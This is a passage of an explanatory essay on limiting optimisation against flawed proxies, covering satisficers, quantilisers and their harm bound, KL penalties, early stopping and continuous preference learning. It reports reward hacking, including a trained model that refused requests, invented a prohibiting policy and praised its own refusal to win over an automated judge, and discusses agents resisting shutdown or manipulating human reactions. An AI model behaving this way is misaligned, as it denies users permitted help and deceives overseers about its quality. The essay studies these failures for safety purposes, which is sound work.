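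I find the comparison with animals more persuasive than the argument from compression. CoinRun suggests that training favours simple functions to some degree, but the function also has to fit the training data. When those data contain billions of pages about what people care about, a system with very simple goals would need some other reason to act as though it cared about all those things. It might do so because this helps it achieve its real goal, but Ngo's three steps do not show that training would produce such a system.

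Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the squiggles being small, but he thought small ones were a natural guess because many utility functions give one point for each item, and an agent can fit in more items by making each one as small as the definition allows. Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before that day and put the probability at about one in four. He thought this figure was unlikely to be wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude, which allows for a probability as low as 0.25%.

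He also said he would not be shocked if such a system's goals were far more complicated than human ones. Training might create preferences much faster than evolution did, and some might survive when the system reflected on what it wanted. So even the best-known advocate of the squiggle maximiser does not think a single simple goal is the most likely outcome.

A system with many complicated goals could still fill the world with copies of something tiny. One reader suggested that if any part of a system's motivation rewards having more of something without limit, the best way to satisfy that part would be to make many copies of something microscopic. Ngo agreed that his argument does not require a single goal. If the system simply adds its goals together, squiggles that take few resources to make could displace everything else it wants, as thermostats displaced people in the earlier resource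 example.

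## Objectives that limit how much is optimised

The agent in the thermostat case is a maximiser, unlike the thermostats it makes. A household thermostat stops heating once the room is warm enough, and does nothing to make the warmth more secure or to heat the house next door. Designers might therefore avoid the thermostat world by giving a capable agent goals it can finish, or by limiting how hard it pursues open-ended ones.

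### Goals with a set point

The simplest approach is to give the agent the thermostat's utility function, which is 0 when the room is between 19°C and 21°C and negative otherwise. The agent then has no reason to want more heat. But a capable agent knows that heaters break and sensors fail, so it can never be certain that the room will stay in that range. If it maximises expected utility, it will try to make that more likely.

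Suppose the agent gets one point if the room stays warm all winter, and each heating system has an independent 10% chance of failing. One system gives an expected score of 0.9, two give 0.99 and three give 0.999. Each further system adds only a tenth as much as the one before, but it always adds something, so the agent keeps building. An agent told to keep one street lit has the same incentive, and could stockpile fuel, guard the power station and stop the council from removing the street lamps. Either agent could use up everything within reach to protect one room or one street, even though neither goal calls for endless copies of anything.

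Designers can penalise the agent for what it uses. If the penalty is 0.001 points per heating system, the agent stops at three, because a fourth would add only 0.0009 points. They can also score only the next five years, which removes any reason to prepare for the distant future. Both changes help, provided that the agent cannot avoid the penalty. An agent penalised only for using electricity from the grid could install a generator, or build a second agent that has no penalty. The penalty is itself a proxy for everything the designers do not want the agent to use up or damage.

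### Settling for good enough

Another option is a satisficer, an agent that looks for a good enough action instead of the best one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong describes one that aims only for a certain level of expected utility. If that level is nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

A satisficer has no need to take extreme measures, but its rule allows them. Suppose it wants at least a 90% chance of a warm room. Switching on the heater gives 95%, and seizing the power station gives 99%. Both meet the threshold, so the agent is indifferent between them.

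Armstrong argues that a satisficer may even have a reason to become a maximiser. One of his readers illustrates this with a game show. A contestant who wants an expected nine paperclips tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the nine and get ten, so before the toss she expects nine, which meets her target.

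Other readers object that this depends on where the designers put the limit. Armstrong's satisficer has a target for its expected score, so it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The designers could instead cap the score itself at nine paperclips, which would make the gamble almost worthless. But an agent that maximises this capped score can still keep raising its chance of reaching the cap, like the agent with the heating systems.

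Armstrong also considers requiring the agent to keep its expected score above the target from then on. He expects that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate cannot fall if it receives no new information. It would then be harmless, but useless for heating a room.

Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli study imperfect decision rules in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which generalises Turner's earlier theorem about keeping options open. One rule draws a few options at random and takes the best of them. Another ranks all available options, weighted equally, and picks at random from the top fraction. If most of the top options involve gaining power, an agent that picks among them at random will usually gain power. Choosing less carefully is therefore not enough to prevent power-seeking, which also depends on the options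 the agent chooses from.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser chooses from the better actions that someone might ordinarily take. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked. A quantiliser makes its choice in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives a probability to each possible action. It might reflect how likely a person would be to take that action.
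2. Rank the actions by their proxy score.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution, for example the top 1%.
4. Choose at random among the actions that remain, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, although it still never takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

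The safety guarantee follows from the last two steps. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Discarding the other actions and rescaling the rest multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

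Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most the base level divided by q. If ordinary actions have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q at 1% has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. This limit holds even if the designers do not know which actions are dangerous. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that quantilising is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

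An invented example shows how the choice of q trades benefit against risk. Suppose people are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans for satisfying goals. The plan to build thermostats gets the highest proxy score. The other 999 plans are safe, and their true values run from 1 to 999 in the same order as their proxy scores.

| Agent | Number of plans it chooses from | Chance of thermostats | Average value of the safe plans |
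|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 100%) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| Quantiliser (q = 10%) | 100 | 1% | 950 |
| Quantiliser (q = 1%) | 10 | 10% | 995 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | None available |

Going from imitation to the top 10% brings most of the benefit. Narrowing further to the top 1% adds little and makes the disaster ten times as likely.

The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers already use something close to it for single answers from a language model. They generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, as Gao and colleagues did. A bad answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Keeping the best of 100 answers therefore has the same upper bound on harm as quantilising at 1%.

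### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. Records of human behaviour are one possible source, but they include fraud and sabotage. A model trained on them may also misjudge the probability of rare actions. If it gives a probability of one in 1,000 to something disastrous that no person would do, a 1% quantiliser might do it one time in ten.

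Repeated choices weaken the guarantee quickly. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each with a one-in-1,000 chance under the base distribution, so that the chance of all three is one in a billion. An agent that quantilises each step separately at 1% can raise each chance to one in ten, and the chance of disaster to one in 1,000. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, so the calculation need not be much harder than ordinary optimisation.

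The guarantee also assumes that the proxy's omissions are only harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the proxy can also miss benefits. Suppose half of the ordinary actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and half do 100 units of unmeasured harm. These effects cancel out on average, but the harmful actions might be the ones with the higher proxy scores. If the unmeasured benefits have no limit, quantilising has no guarantee, and plain imitation has the best guarantee.

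Carey tested quantilisers on three computer games with flawed scores, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In one, a simulated hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximising agents in all three games. The 1% quantiliser also clearly beat simple imitation in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game with a theoretical guarantee.

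### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues analysed. It lowers a model's score as its behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training.

A model that maximises the penalised score behaves like the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway example, with power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty therefore means less optimisation power. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this result in its analysis.

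Unlike a quantiliser, the penalty puts no fixed limit on how much more likely any one answer can become. Suppose β is 1, and a bad answer with a base probability of one in a million mistakenly scores 20 points more than every other answer. The Boltzmann formula multiplies its weight by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the model gives that answer 99.8% of the time. A 1% quantiliser would give it at most once in 10,000 times.

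Recent experiments raise doubts about whether the penalty works in practice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score well with an automated judge, and used a much larger model as the standard of true quality. The trained model exploited the judge in a similar way with no penalty and at all four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

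The penalty can even do harm if training without it would produce a better model than the reference model. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was making a model cheat less, but a strong penalty pulled the model back towards its starting behaviour, and its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks that a fixed rule can score.

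Ackermann and colleagues propose steering training away from sharp peaks in the score, where a small change in the model changes the score a lot. They argue that exploits often occur at such peaks, and their method did better than the KL penalty across a range of experiments. The method looks like a defence against the narrow spike in value that Cross and colleagues describe. But Ackermann and colleagues do not show that it avoids broad regions where the score is wrong, and the thermostat objective has that kind of error because it overrates a whole class of worlds.

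### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the true score starts to fall. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to choose when to stop. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting models won more comparisons than models trained with a KL penalty.

Stopping at the right time requires frequent checks against something other than the proxy. *EvalStop* (2026) found that evaluating models after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time by catching failing runs early, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. The usual measure of training progress could not replace these evaluations, because it improves in both healthy and failing runs.

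Predicting the right moment is harder. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 training runs on coding problems. A model's initial tendency to cheat was not enough to predict when detectable cheating would begin, because the training recipe and chance also mattered. But a simulator built from the runs predicted the timing for a given recipe better than five real runs of that recipe did, so developers may get some warning.

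These results come from a forgiving setting, in which the developers could compare the proxy with a better measure and go back to an earlier model if a new one was bad. Going back to an earlier model would not restore a city that an agent had already turned into thermostats. Stopping training early also limits only how much training changes the system, so a finished system that searches for plans can still optimise hard when someone uses it.

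### What the limits cost

The inequality behind the quantiliser applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If an ordinary research plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of curing a certain disease, a 1% quantiliser can raise this to at most one in ten million. It can reliably do what people sometimes do well, but it can't make extremely rare successes likely.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people do not know how to do. They distinguish objectives that evaluate outcomes, such as curing cancer, from objectives that evaluate actions directly, as imitation does. A quantiliser combines the two, using the proxy to evaluate outcomes and the base distribution to limit actions. Their result about moderate optimisation gives some hope that a good compromise exists.

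Competition makes a cautious setting hard to keep. MIRI's example is an agent that trades on the stock market and could cause a crash. A firm whose agent chooses from the top 10% of ordinary trades will usually earn less than a rival whose agent chooses from the top 0.1%, at least until something goes wrong. If the firm lowers q to match its rival, the limit on expected harm rises a hundredfold. If it doesn't, it may lose its customers to the rival, whose agent could still cause a crash.

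### Learning preferences continuously

Designers can keep improving a flawed proxy instead of limiting how hard an agent pursues it. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe the usual method for language models, in which developers collect people's judgements of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model on them, continue training the language model and then repeat the process. Each round takes time and money, especially when the judges are experts such as doctors.

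Which answers people label matters as much as how many they label. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad, divided equally among 100 kinds, and the proxy scores all of these bad answers too highly. Each kind then appears about once in 10,000 answers, so people who label 7,000 ordinary answers will probably miss about half of the kinds, and further training can exploit the ones they miss. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead select answers that a model might give after training on the proxy or on a corrected version of it. In their simplified model, about 1,500 labels would then be enough to find all 100 kinds with 95% probability. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattery, reward hacking persisted when people labelled ordinary answers but decreased when they labelled answers chosen by this method.

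In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically read answers from the model being trained and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. When the reward model was fixed, the score kept rising while results on outside tests eventually fell. The evolving penalties allowed training to continue for longer and gave better results.

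This depends on the reviewer recognising the flaws. Liu and colleagues also trained models against judges that reason before giving a score. One model learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that prohibited it and then praise its own refusal. The much larger model used as the measure of true quality gave such answers high scores. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge in a public benchmark, where the model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against the baseline.

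Continuous learning has one clear advantage over a limit on optimisation in the thermostat case. A quantiliser can go on counting thermostats as satisfied goals for as long as it runs, but an agent that treats its objective as an estimate of what people want can learn that the estimate was wrong from their reaction to the first few thermostats. It would also have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that its plan is bad. But if it treats people's reactions as a score to raise rather than as information about what they want, it may try to manipulate those reactions.

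Limits and learning can support each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about a series of proxies suggests that corrections work only if the world changes slowly enough for people to keep up, and a limit on optimisation can give them time to do so. Learning lets designers move the limit as they gain confidence. Ackermann and colleagues study one version, in which developers periodically reset the KL penalty so that it measures distance from a more recent model. The model can then keep improving, but the movement each limit allows compounds, like the effects of a quantiliser's repeated choices. After ten resets, a model that has never moved far from its latest reference may be a long way from the original, so people have to check each new reference before training continues.
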